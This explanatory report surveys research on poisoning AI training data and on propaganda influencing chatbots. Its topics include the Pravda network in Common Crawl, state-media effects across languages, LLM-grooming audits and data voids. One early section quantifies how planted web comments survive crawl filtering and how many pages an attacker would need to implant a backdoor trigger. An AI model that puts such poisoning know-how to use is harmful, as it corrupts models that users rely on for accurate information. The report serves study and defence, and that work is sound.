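Each probability applies only to pages that got through the step before. The researchers took real pages from Common Crawl and, in their own copies, replaced the existing comments with planted questions and answers averaging 37.5 words. They then ran the pages through the public tools used to build Dolma 3, an open training collection. For every million crawled pages, the results work out as follows:

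| Step | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| The planted comment survives conversion to plain text | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| The page passes rules on length, repetition and blocked addresses | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| The page passes a check for English | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| The page scores high enough for quality | 47.1% | 1,300 |

That gives the overall figure of about 0.13%. Removing duplicate documents made no further difference.

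Very little of this loss comes from filters detecting an attack. Pages with their original comments passed the three filters 7.2% of the time and pages with planted comments 5.5%, a difference Graf and colleagues do not consider significant. The filters look for spam, foreign languages and poor writing, but do not check whether statements are true. One planted comment, which claimed that gravity does not exist in Australia, scored far above the quality threshold. The researchers also had GPT-4.1 rewrite comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters, but survival did not improve significantly, possibly because the attacker could not change most of the text on the page.

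The first step in the table probably overstates how many pages an outsider could post on, because a page that displays comments may not accept them from strangers. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comment systems, only 84,429, or 23%, let visitors post without an account. If an attacker used only such pages, and they passed the later steps as often as other pages, the overall figure would fall from 0.13% to about 0.03%. The researchers also couldn't see spam protection that runs on a site's own server, and this would reduce the figure further. Common Crawl says its crawler does not log in to websites, so comments that only members can read should not appear in its data.

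The estimate of 0.03% is lower than Wikipedia's 0.067%, but it is a share of crawled pages, whereas Wikipedia's figure is a share of documents in the finished collection. The filters discard most crawled pages, so the pages counted in the estimate could make up considerably more than 0.03% of the finished collection.

In earlier experiments, 250 poisoned documents produced a gibberish backdoor. Graf and colleagues calculate that an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and 1 million pages to get that many into the collection. They assume the attacker picks pages at random, the great majority of which have no comments. A comment on a crawled page has about a 4% chance of reaching the collection, so an attacker who chose pages with open comment sections would need far fewer attempts.

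Some developers use a language model to rewrite messy web pages as cleaner prose before training, and gibberish might not survive this. When Graf and colleagues did it with GPT-4o-mini, the random characters used in a gibberish attack survived in 1.2% of documents, and the trigger for a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers survived in 6.7%. Claims that one brand is better than another survived in 65.3%. Rewriting therefore removes most of the poison that works in very small amounts but keeps most of the plain false claims, which probably need many more documents to have an effect.

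Graf and colleagues also tested advertisements, since advertisers can place text on other people's pages. None of the more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl contained a text advertisement. Advertisements usually load through JavaScript, which runs in the reader's browser after the page arrives, and Common Crawl saves pages without running it. The researchers then loaded 10,000 of the pages in a browser that runs JavaScript and still found no advertiser's text that a text-based pipeline could extract.

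The researchers simulated all of this, although they did post comments to a test site on their own computers. The site used the default settings of WordPress, which runs most of the comment sections they found. The comments appeared intact in the extracted text.

### Propaganda sites in Common Crawl

DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline*, published in April 2026, audited Common Crawl for articles from the Pravda network's English-language site. The archive contained 37 of them in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later.

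The site publishes a sitemap, a directory of its pages that crawlers can follow, which makes it easy to copy. DFRLab believes this accounts for part of the increase, and suspects that the crawler also began to treat the domain as more valuable. Links from other sites may have contributed to that. *Common Crawl, LLM Training Data, and the Domain Authority Question*, by the blogger metehanai, summarises Mozilla research which found that Common Crawl visits well-connected domains more often. ISD, a research organisation that studies disinformation, has found hundreds of outside pages that cite the Pravda network. Nobody has shown that those links caused the increase, but they could have helped even if the linking sites didn't intend it.

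For scale, Ostendorff, Stewart and Çelikkanat (2025), in *November 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available*, report 2.29 billion pages in that month's crawl alone:

40,000 ÷ 2,290,000,000 ≈ 0.0017%

That is about one page in 57,000, which is an overestimate because the 40,000 pages accumulated over many crawls. But the count covers only the network's English-language site, and DFRLab expects the imbalance to be greater in other languages, where there is less competing text.

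DFRLab writes that such a concentration of propaganda "will almost certainly skew future LLM responses" on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. The audit did not measure that effect. A tiny share of the whole archive could still be a large share of the pages on an obscure subject, but DFRLab did not count pages by subject.

The closest experiment is by Graf and colleagues. When planted text made up 0.001% of the training data, their largest model's preference for the brand that text favoured rose by 11.2 percentage points before instruction tuning and by 2.3 points after it. But all of that text pushed the same preference. The Pravda pages cover many subjects, and a developer's filters would remove some of the pages, so the effect on any one claim would probably be smaller.

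### From archived to influential

DFRLab also tested whether a model had learned from propaganda in the archive. It used Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model from Meta that has not been through post-training. The researchers gave the model the opening sentence of an article and checked whether it could continue with the original text. The model's training data ends in December 2023, before the Pravda network published most of its articles, so they could not test it properly on those and used older material instead.

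In one test, Llama reproduced almost word for word a January 2023 article from the Russian state outlet RT that repeated a false claim about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times that year. Common Crawl also held nearly 10,000 pages from Reliable Russian News, a site belonging to the long-running Russian influence campaign Doppelgänger, but the researchers could not get Llama to reproduce any of the site's content.

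DFRLab also tested Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms that distributes state media under other names. Many of its sites are in Common Crawl, but the pages DFRLab checked had no text there, because their text loads through JavaScript and the crawler never captured it. Press releases on the same domains don't depend on JavaScript. Llama reproduced one of them, in which the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN announced a documentary about the Iraq War, almost word for word.

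The RT result is strong evidence that Llama was trained on that article's text, probably many times, but it doesn't show where the text came from. Meta could have collected the article from Common Crawl, from RT directly or from one of the sites that copy RT's work. The source of the CGTN announcement is also uncertain, because companies send out press releases so that many sites will publish them.

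DFRLab warns that a page in Common Crawl may never enter a model's training data, because developers such as Meta filter the archive first. It also warns that this kind of test can't reconstruct exactly what a model was trained on. These caveats fit the evidence, a few texts in a single model, better than the article's opening claim that training data "has already been compromised".

The failures are harder to interpret than the successes. DFRLab takes the Doppelgänger result as a sign that archiving a page doesn't guarantee that a model will learn from it. That is true, but the test doesn't show whether Meta's filters removed the pages or Llama was trained on them and didn't memorise them. Models tend to memorise passages that appear many times in their training data, and may be unable to recite a page that appears only once or twice.

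Even a perfect recitation is weak evidence of how the model would answer a question. A prompt that begins with RT's first sentence makes the model more likely to continue in RT's voice. The same model may also have been trained on articles that debunk the claim, and could draw on those when a user asks whether the laboratories existed. Post-training can also change the answer. In Graf and colleagues' largest model, instruction tuning eliminated the effect of planted comments that had no question-and-answer labels, though that model was far smaller than Llama.

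A recitation test can also miss influence. A model might pick up a slant from thousands of articles that make the same argument in different words, without being able to recite any of them. To measure that influence directly, researchers would need to train two models that differ only in whether their training data includes those articles, then ask both the same questions about Ukraine.

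## Has state-controlled media already changed what models say?

*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, Nature, May 2026) argues that governments' control of the press already influences what commercial assistants say about those governments, because it shapes the text the models learn from. The paper combines six studies, including an experiment that compared versions of an older open model with and without extra training on Chinese state media. Developers keep their training data secret, so outsiders can't follow the whole process in a commercial model. The team instead tested each step separately, and no single study proves the claim.

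### State text on ordinary web pages

China's Publicity Department, the Communist Party body that supervises the press, scripts some news articles for the country's media to run. The team searched CulturaX for text from these articles and from articles on the party's study app, Xuexi Qiangguo. CulturaX is a public collection of training data drawn from Common Crawl, with 189.5 million documents in Chinese.

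The team describes its method in *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, on a companion website. The team split each document into runs of five consecutive words, scored their overlap with the state articles from 0 to 1, and counted a score of at least 0.2 as a match. This low threshold catches pages that reuse only part of an article, but it may also catch some that merely quote the same speech.

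About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total. The share was much higher on political subjects, peaking at 24% among documents with keywords about party plenums, the periodic meetings of the Central Committee. For comparison, Chinese Wikipedia makes up about 0.04% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX.

Blocking official domains would not remove all of this text, because copies circulate elsewhere. Brandon Stewart, one of the researchers, explains in Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026) that the same phrasing passes through newspapers, apps and reposts until it seems like general background.

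An independent audit, *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026), found much less state text. It searched another public collection, FineWeb-2, for pages from the websites of known state outlets, which made up 0.2% of the Chinese pages. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the audits used different collections and methods. Searching by domain misses state text copied onto other sites, which comparing the wording can catch.

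### From training data to answers

Developers might have noticed this material and removed it before training. To check, the team tested whether five commercial models had memorised it. *Memorization Evidence*, another page on the companion site, describes the test. The researchers selected 1,000 phrases typical of state-coordinated media and 1,000 typical of other Chinese web text. They gave each model the first half of a phrase and compared its continuation with the real ending. Roughly speaking, a phrase counted as memorised if fewer than 40% of the characters would have to change to make the two identical.

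The models completed between 3% and 10% of the state phrases, at least as often as the ordinary ones. Official Chinese is formulaic, so a model might sometimes guess the end of a slogan it had seen only in other versions. But it would need to have read a good deal of official language to do that, so developers probably had not filtered such text out.

A model can recite a slogan and still answer a question critically, so the team ran an experiment to test whether training on state media text changes answers. They gave three versions of Meta's Llama 2 13B additional pretraining. The Fortune journalist Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* that they chose this model because its original training data contained little or no Chinese state media. One version was trained on state-scripted news, another on unscripted news from state-controlled outlets, and a third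 on general Chinese web text from CulturaX. The researchers asked each version about Chinese leaders, institutions and politics, and used GPT-4o to judge whether its answers were more favourable than those of a baseline model without the additional pretraining.

After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer in nearly 80% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses* shows that training on other state-controlled news or general web text also made the answers more favourable. Some of the effect therefore came from training on more Chinese text of any kind, so the 80% figure on its own overstates the effect of the scripts. The ranking of the three collections is better evidence of the scripts' influence. Scripted news had the largest effect, followed by other state-controlled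 news and then general web text. State-coordinated material made up 1.64% of the general text, which would be only about 105 documents in 6,400.

The 80% figure measures how often an answer was more favourable, not by how much. In one case, the change was large enough to reverse the answer. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the baseline model said that it was. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model said that China was a democracy and that its socialist system fully reflected "people's democracy".

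In Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the researchers caution that recently added documents influence a model more than earlier ones. They trained Llama on the articles in a concentrated block at the end of pretraining, whereas in a commercial model's training data the articles are scattered among billions of other pages, some of which contradict them. The experiment shows that scripted news can shift answers in the government's favour, but not how large the shift is in ChatGPT.

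### The same question in two languages

The additional pretraining had a larger effect when the researchers put their questions to Llama in Chinese than when they used English. If commercial models had learned from the same kind of text, they too should describe China's government more favourably in Chinese. The team put the same questions to four models in both languages and had an AI judge compare each pair of answers. According to Osmonbekov, the judge preferred the Chinese-language answer, as the more favourable to China's leaders and institutions, at these rates:

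| Model | Chinese-language answer more favourable |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus | 88.2% |

These judges were not independent, because GPT-4o judged the GPT models and Claude Opus judged the Claude models. Nine human annotators therefore compared GPT-3.5's answers in a blind test. They rated the Chinese-language answer as more favourable to the Chinese government 75.3% of the time, close to the AI judge's figure for the same model. For questions unrelated to China, their choices did not differ meaningfully from chance. If Chinese prompts only made the model more polite or upbeat, those answers should have shown a difference too.

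Waight and colleagues had written the questions themselves, and their wording might have exaggerated the gap, so they repeated the comparison with real questions from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, and from Chinese question-and-answer sites. They report that the pattern held, grew with model size, and also appeared in answers about Russia and North Korea. Both governments are on good terms with Beijing, so favourable coverage in Chinese state media could explain the answers about them, but the researchers did not trace those answers to particular text.

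### Press freedom in 37 countries

People may write more favorably about their own country in their own language, whether or not a government controls the press. If so, models should describe every government more favorably when users write in its national language. The team tested this for 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its main language, by comparing answers in that language with answers in English.

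For countries with little press freedom, models' answers were more favourable to the government in the national language than in English. For countries with a free press, the two languages differed little, and in some cases the answers in the national language were slightly less favourable. Ordinary patriotism doesn't explain this difference between countries.

This result is a correlation, and countries without a free press differ from others in many ways. Some have languages with little text online, and citizens who fear punishment may keep their criticism off the web even when no official has scripted anything. The experiment with Llama gives a causal mechanism for China, but nobody has yet traced text from the press to a model's answers in the other countries.

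The audit by Li and colleagues makes the same mechanism plausible for small languages. State outlets supplied 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb-2, 8.3% of the Turkmen and 7.8% of the Belarusian. In this audit, state outlets include independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. Such broadcasters account for all of the 7.7% in Norwegian Nynorsk, but outlets under government editorial control supply more than half of the state-media pages in Uyghur and Belarusian. The controlling government need not be the local one, since US-funded Radio Free Asia is also labelled as government-controlled.

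### Other causes of the language gap

Developers also shape a model's political answers in post-training, and the commercial audits test only the finished product. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) attributes geopolitical bias mainly to post-training. It compares seven families of models before and after that stage. The post-trained models in five families were more favourable to China when prompted in Chinese than in English, and those in the other two were less favourable, a split that could easily arise by chance. Post-training also did not reliably enlarge the effect of the prompt's language.

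The figures for the models before post-training support Waight and colleagues more. All seven moved towards China when the prompt was in Chinese, though some moved very little. If each had been equally likely to move either way, all seven would have moved the same way only about once in 64 times. The families probably share much of their training text, so they are not seven independent tests. Still, the results are compatible with both explanations being true, with post-training setting most of a model's general leaning and pretraining text adding a difference between languages. The experiment with Llama shows that pretraining can produce such a difference, but it can't show how much of the gap in a commercial model comes from pretraining.

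Refusals are another possible cause. For *An Export We Don't Want*, the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, ran tests from Australia on ten commercial models. The models refused 34% of requests for political criticism of authorities in five countries that punish it, such as China and Thailand, compared with 14% for five freer countries. Fortune (2026) reports that the board could not determine why. According to Osmonbekov, local criminal laws appeared in the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Pro for nearly all its refusals about Thailand and Cambodia, while Gemini 3 Flash refused none of the requests for political material. The difference between two models from one company suggests that post-training affects refusals at least as much as the web text does.

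Refusals could have distorted the Nature study, because its judges treated a refusal like any other answer and usually preferred a substantive answer to a refusal. A model that refused in English but answered in Chinese would have tended to look more favourable in Chinese. When the team repeated the audit on newer models, it dropped every question that a model had refused in either language, and the gap between the languages remained.

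In assistants that search the web, retrieval can also make answers differ between languages. Li and colleagues gave four models state-media articles and asked them which country various disputed territories belong to. When a question in a country's language retrieved articles only from that country's outlets, the answers diverged more between languages, most of all when the articles were English ones written for foreigners. Using articles from all the claimants' media made the answers more consistent, but those answers also agreed least with Wikipedia, the team's standard of accuracy. The models were older ones, including GPT-4o, and Li and colleagues leave testing current models to later work.

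Other comparisons between languages have given mixed results. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on 24 issues and found that changing the prompt's language was particularly effective at changing their stance. The paper treats this as a sign that pretraining data matters, but it didn't test the data directly. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) found only marginal differences after translating its prompts into Russian, French and Chinese. Those prompts pitted one country against another, whereas Waight and colleagues asked about leaders and institutions, so its result doesn't necessarily conflict with theirs.

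Chinese-made models sometimes do worse in English than in Chinese, the reverse of the usual pattern. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that 15 of 17 models answered questions about Taiwan's sovereignty differently in the two languages. It scored answers out of 10, marking down refusals and the party's account. Several Western models scored lower in Chinese, but DeepSeek Chat scored 5 in Chinese and only 1 in English. China Media Project's *Alibaba's AI Bias Problem* reports that Alibaba's Qwen followed the leadership's line more closely in English than in Chinese. That test used a single question, but it suggests that a developer's choices can outweigh the influence of web text.

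### The repeat on newer models

The Nature paper spent almost a year and a half in review, and by the time it appeared, companies had essentially retired the models in it. The team therefore repeated its audits on models from 2026 and published the results on the paper's companion website. These results are not peer-reviewed, and they are not an independent replication because the same team produced them.

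*Model Audit* tests nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, on 828 questions. It uses a panel of six AI judges instead of one judge from the same company. All nine models were more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English.

DeepSeek V4 Pro had a small gap between languages, with the Chinese answer winning about 59% of comparisons, but only because its English answers already favoured Beijing. *Cross-Model Audit* compares the models in the same language and ranks DeepSeek V4 Pro as the most favourable to China in both Chinese and English, so a small language gap does not show that a model is neutral.

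Across 38 countries, the team reports a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and how much more favourable a model's answers are in the national language than in English. This is very strong, since a correlation of −1 would mean that the points fell exactly on a downward line. The countries are apparently the 37 from *Cross-National Audit* plus China, which that page shows as a reference point. Each country's point is an average over many questions, which removes much of the variation between single answers, so the correlation is little help in predicting any one answer.

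The newer models also completed state phrases from memory at much higher rates than the older ones. Larger models generally memorise more, so an increase is unsurprising, but changes in the test make its size hard to judge. The newer models were told to continue the text without commentary and could write up to 256 tokens, compared with 64 for the older ones. The revised scoring searched the whole reply for the best match, which gives longer replies more chances to succeed. Comparing state phrases with ordinary ones within the same model is more reliable, and the newer models still completed the state phrases at least as often as the ordinary ones.

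The repeat shows that the language gap has persisted, but it adds no new evidence about the cause, because the pretraining experiment on the site still uses Llama 2.

### An unintended effect and a new incentive

Waight and colleagues call what they found "institutional influence" and think it was probably unintended, which would mean it was not data poisoning. A government scripts the news to control what its citizens read, and the text can then reach a model without the government doing anything more. In Good Authority, the researchers write that they have no evidence that governments were trying to influence models in the past.

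Independent publishers that block crawlers can unintentionally add to the influence of state-controlled media on models. In the English text that Li and colleagues examined, the share of state-media pages from controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Much of the recent rise occurred because independent state outlets had begun to block crawlers, while most controlled outlets had not. The increase partly reflects the use of 2025 labels for every year, but with 2022 labels the share still rose from 33% to 82%. State media of all kinds made up only 0.19% of the English pages in 2025.

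The effect could still give governments a reason to pursue it deliberately. A state that already pays for scripted news gets some influence over foreign-made models at no extra cost, and now has published evidence that the text can change their answers. Models also obscure where the text came from. Someone who reads a Chinese state newspaper can see who published it and discount what it says, but a chatbot that has learned the same argument presents it in a neutral voice, with no sign of whose interests it serves. The Nature paper says this "severs information and opinion from their source" and compares it to laundering (quoted in Hendrix 2026, *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*). The researchers fear that this makes propaganda more persuasive, but none of the six studies tested how readers respond.

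The value of such influence also depends on whom it reaches. The effect is strongest in the government's own language, and many people who use that language already live under the government's media controls. But the additional training on Chinese state media also changed Llama's answers in other languages, especially those with similar writing systems, such as traditional Chinese and Japanese. Traditional Chinese is the standard script in Taiwan, whose people Beijing particularly wants to persuade.

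To reach readers elsewhere, a government would probably do better to publish in their languages. Russia already does so on a large scale. Li and colleagues compared how state-controlled outlets in Russia and Ukraine cover the war, using 215,984 English-language articles from Russia and 4,066 from Ukraine. The Russian outlets wrote that Crimea "rejoined" Russia, while the Ukrainian outlets wrote that Russia annexed it. Nobody has measured how far such an imbalance in volume moves a commercial model's answers in English, or how much influence a government would gain by publishing another million articles.

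## Are state propaganda campaigns changing what chatbots answer?

The Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin news in dozens of languages, is the best-known suspected case of LLM grooming. It is unrelated to the newspaper Pravda. Several groups have measured how often chatbots repeat the network's claims or cite Russian state sources. Their figures range from 1% to 71% of answers, depending largely on which questions they asked and what they counted. Chatbots do repeat Russian falsehoods, mostly when they search the web on a subject that reliable outlets barely cover. There is much less evidence that mass publishing has changed what models learn in training.

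The network, also called Portal Kombat, started in April 2022, about two months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, according to the Ukrainian outlet United24 Media. Its sites produce little original content. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* (2025) describes them as seemingly independent pages that collect material from Russian state media, pro-Kremlin influencers and officials. In early 2025 the network had at least 150 domains in 46 languages, aimed at 49 countries, according to The Daily Declaration (2025). It was publishing more than 10,000 articles a day, or about 3.6 million a year.

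NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, says the network operates from Moscow. In *Talking points*, an investigation for the research organisation ISD, Maristany de las Casas (2025) more cautiously calls the network "Russian-aligned" and says it targets more than 80 countries.

### Who the articles are for

The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, coined the term "LLM grooming" in a February 2025 report on the network. It found the sites so awkward for people to use that their main purpose seemed to be automated publishing. The sites also have few readers. The Decoder cites estimates from the analytics firm Similarweb that one of them gets fewer than 1,000 visitors a day.

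The most quoted evidence of intent comes from John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow. In January 2025 he told a conference of Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". The remark shows that people in Russian propaganda circles had thought of influencing AI this way, but Dougan didn't mention the Pravda network in it.

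Mass publishing has other possible explanations. Copying and translating by machine is cheap, and the sites may help banned material circulate. DFRLab points out that Wikipedia links to Pravda pages could help content from sanctioned outlets such as RT and Sputnik get around restrictions. A contractor who needs to impress a client would also publish in bulk, whether or not it affected any chatbot. In *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the American Sunlight Project's researchers wrote only of a "potential intent" to make chatbots reproduce propaganda. Meduza (2025) summarised their report more strongly, saying that AI was probably the main target.

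### Two audits, a month apart

The Pravda network became famous through a March 2025 NewsGuard audit, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025), which tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network's sites had spread. According to Gizmodo, the chatbots repeated the claims in 33.55% of answers, debunked them in 48.22% and gave no real answer in 18.22%. These percentages are consistent with 450 answers, or three from each chatbot for each claim. Seven of the ten chatbots linked to Pravda articles.

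NewsGuard concluded that the Pravda network had "infected" Western AI systems, but the test doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Pravda sites copy their claims from other outlets, so a chatbot can repeat one without having taken it from a Pravda page.

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) report a similar audit from April 2025 that produced a far lower figure. They put 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 through the ordinary web interfaces. They ran each prompt four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, which gave 416 answers. Five prompts came from NewsGuard's report, three dealt with well-known claims that major media had debunked, and five closely followed details that appeared only in Pravda stories, such as those about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia.

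Only 21 answers (5%) confirmed a false claim. A Pravda site appeared among the sources of 34 answers (8%), almost all from Copilot. Only four answers (1%) used it to support the claim. Most of the others warned that the claim was unverified or tied it to known disinformation, though about a third of them presented Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports".

Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for using obscure prompts meant to evade safety filters, but the choice of prompts can't explain the whole gap between the two studies' results. In the Alyukov study, 160 of the 416 answers came from NewsGuard's five prompts. Even if all 21 failures had been among those 160, the failure rate for those prompts would have been 13%, well below the 33% NewsGuard reported.

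Some of the remaining difference may come from the choice of chatbots, since NewsGuard also tested six that the April study left out. The publicity around NewsGuard's report may also have contributed, because it put debunkings of these claims online, where chatbots could find them.

Scoring may also have affected the results. Alyukov and colleagues say that NewsGuard grouped answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. In an earlier NewsGuard audit, from 2024, 152 of 570 answers contained a false Russian narrative and another 29 repeated one with a disclaimer, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Leading AI chatbots spread Russian disinformation narratives, new research shows*. Counting those 29 answers as failures raises the failure rate from 27% to 32%.

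The April study's 416 answers came from only 13 prompts, each repeated 32 times, so replacing a few of them could have changed the result considerably.

### How a data void works

In the April study, the five prompts built on obscure Pravda stories drew 20 Pravda citations, NewsGuard's five prompts drew 14, and the three prompts about well-known claims drew none. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the chatbots cited Pravda because they found little else, not because anyone had groomed them.

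*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), a study commissioned by the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), describes a recent example. In July 2026, Russian state media reported a Defence Ministry announcement that Russian troops had taken Volnoye, a village in Ukraine's Dnipropetrovsk region. According to GDI, this never happened. Other news organisations had no capture to report, so a chatbot that searched for the village found mainly the announcement and copies of it.

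When GDI asked Mistral Large whether Russia had taken Volnoye, it answered that Russia had. Claude Sonnet 5 attributed the claim to the Russian ministry and added that it could find no independent confirmation. The claim was weeks old, so the models almost certainly got it from searches rather than training.

Mistral's answer also varied by chance when GDI asked the same question eight times. Sometimes it presented the capture as fact, and sometimes it attributed the claim to the ministry, with or without a warning. At other times it answered that there was no evidence, because the Institute for the Study of War, which tracks the front line, did not list Volnoye among recent losses. A user who asks only once can't tell that the next answer might be the opposite.

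GDI chose all its questions from subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media hardly cover. Claude repeated a contested or false claim in 70% of 128 answers and Mistral in 71%. But GDI counted an answer as repeating a claim even if the chatbot went on to question it. Of the answers that repeated a claim, Claude flagged or contradicted it in 60% and Mistral in 20%. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of them and Mistral in 48%, which is about 20% of all 128 answers for Claude and 34% for Mistral.

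These rates are still high for questions an ordinary person might ask about the war, but they come from few questions. If GDI asked each one eight times, as it did with Volnoye, there were only 16.

Alyukov and colleagues treat data voids and grooming as competing explanations, but a campaign can succeed by filling voids. They consider this possibility and reply that the Pravda network copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media cover the subject, whereas an operation targeting voids would concentrate on obscure topics. That is a fair argument about what the operators intend, but it shows much less about the effect, because anyone who publishes 10,000 articles a day on a wide range of subjects will fill many voids without looking for them. Lawfare describes the same process for Storm-1516, another Russian operation. Once a story has spread through enough fringe outlets, AI systems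 that summarise the web reinforce it.

### Citing a source and repeating a falsehood

Maristany de las Casas instead counted how often chatbots cited any source attributed to the Russian state. The count covered official channels, state media such as RT, and sites with covert links to Russian intelligence or influence operations. He tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek on five subjects related to the war, in five languages. For each subject he wrote a neutral question, a biased one, and a "malicious" one that demanded support for a fixed opinion. In one malicious prompt, he asked for sources about Ukrainian refugees plotting terrorist attacks in Europe.

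Such sources appeared in nearly 18% of the 300 answers. The rate was 11% for neutral questions, 18% for biased ones and 24% for malicious ones. Only two links led to the Pravda network. The 18% figure doesn't measure misinformation, because an answer that cites a Russian ministry may be accurate, for example if the user asked for Russia's position.

The count can also miss influence. Alongside reliable sources on alleged Ukrainian war crimes, ChatGPT cited an RT article reposted by an obscure Azerbaijani site, which a reader could easily mistake for independent reporting. The count also left out the pro-Russian influencers whose posts Grok quotes. GDI found that Claude sometimes searched the web without producing any citations to count, so the researchers had to work out its sources by reading the answers.

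The four audits compare as follows:

| Audit | Questions | What counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | 15 false claims spread by Pravda sites | Repeats the claim | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 prompts, 10 of them on obscure claims | Confirms the claim | 5% |
| | | Cites a Pravda site | 8% |
| | | Cites a Pravda site in support of the claim | 1% |
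| Maristany de las Casas, October 2025 | 15 questions, each in five languages | Cites any Russian state-attributed source | 18% |
| GDI, October 2026 | Subjects with little mainstream coverage | Repeats the claim, even with a warning | 70% and 71% |
| | | Presents the claim as true | about 20% and 34% |

Whether Claude's answer about Volnoye counts as a failure depends on the definition. GDI would count it as repeating the claim, and Maristany de las Casas would count it as citing a state source if it linked to one. Alyukov and colleagues would probably not count it as a failure, because Claude did not confirm the claim.

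Language made little difference in the ISD test. Russian sources appeared in 12 of 60 answers in Spanish and Italian and 9 of 60 in French and German. But these languages all have plenty of independent reporting on the war, so the result doesn't rule out larger effects in languages with less. The Nature study of state media found clear differences between languages, but it measured how favourably models described governments, not which sources they cited.

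Web search matters more than what a model has learned. The Institute of the Estonian Language tested roughly the learned part alone by making 60 models push back against propaganda without web search or other tools, according to *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026). The institute asked 75 questions about 14 propaganda narratives, in three languages, and scored each answer from 1 to 5, according to The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* Anthropic's Claude models did best, but the judge was also a Claude model, though disinformation experts had validated it. Mistral's models ranked in the bottom third.

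The ranking suggests that a developer's choices affect how well a model resists propaganda. It can't show whether the Pravda pages in Common Crawl changed any of the models, because no version trained without those pages is available for comparison.

### Half a million answers a month?

Audits measure how chatbots respond to researchers' questions, and hardly anyone outside the AI companies knows what ordinary users ask. The American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* tries to fill the gap for the European Union. It estimates at least 504,060 "Russian-influenced" answers about Ukraine a month, by multiplying four quantities:

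monthly news visits × share about Ukraine × prompts per visit × share of answers with Russian influence

The estimate of news visits multiplies each country's population by the share of people who use chatbots for news, according to a Reuters survey. It counts each of these users as visiting once a month, even those who ask about the news every morning. The estimate is therefore too low, possibly by a lot.

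The share about Ukraine is less reliable. It comes from Google Trends, which scores the popularity of search terms relative to one another, with the top term at 100. In the project's example, the World Cup and Donald Trump are the only two search topics. If the World Cup scores 100 and Trump scores 50, his share of searches is 50/150, or 33%. If a third topic also scored 100, his share would drop to 20%, even if nobody searched for him any less. The result depends on which topics are compared. It also relies on people asking chatbots about the same things they search for on Google.

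The number of prompts per visit is an average across all topics, taken from a study by the Nielsen Norman Group, a research firm. It is probably the least troublesome of the four, though people may ask more or fewer questions about a war than about a recipe.

The last quantity, 18%, is the weakest. The project took it from the ISD test, and it gives equal weight to neutral, biased and malicious questions. Using it here assumes that a third of Europeans who asked about Ukraine demanded evidence for a pro-Russian opinion. With the 11% for neutral questions, the estimate falls to about 308,000. The 18% also includes any answer that cites a Russian source, even if the answer contains no Russian falsehood.

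The figure also does not measure the Pravda network's success, though the project presents it as a measure of exposure to "groomed outputs". At most two of ISD's 300 answers contained a Pravda link. If that rate held for all users, the same calculation would give about 19,000 answers a month. The project calls its total a conservative baseline and lists only reasons it might be too low. But some of the errors inflate it, so "at least" is not justified.

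### Israel's contracts

Russia's intentions towards chatbots have to be inferred, but Israel's are partly documented. The Foreign Agents Registration Act, a 1938 US law, requires people who work for foreign governments to register with the Justice Department and file their contracts and the material they distribute.

Clock Tower X, a firm run by Donald Trump's former campaign manager Brad Parscale, registered on 18 September 2025 for work under a $6 million contract running to the end of the year, according to Sludge (2025). The advertising group Havas had hired it on Israel's behalf. Most of the work was aimed at young people on social media, but Responsible Statecraft found that the firm had also agreed to provide "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations". This is far more direct evidence of intent to influence chatbots than anyone has produced for the Pravda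 network.

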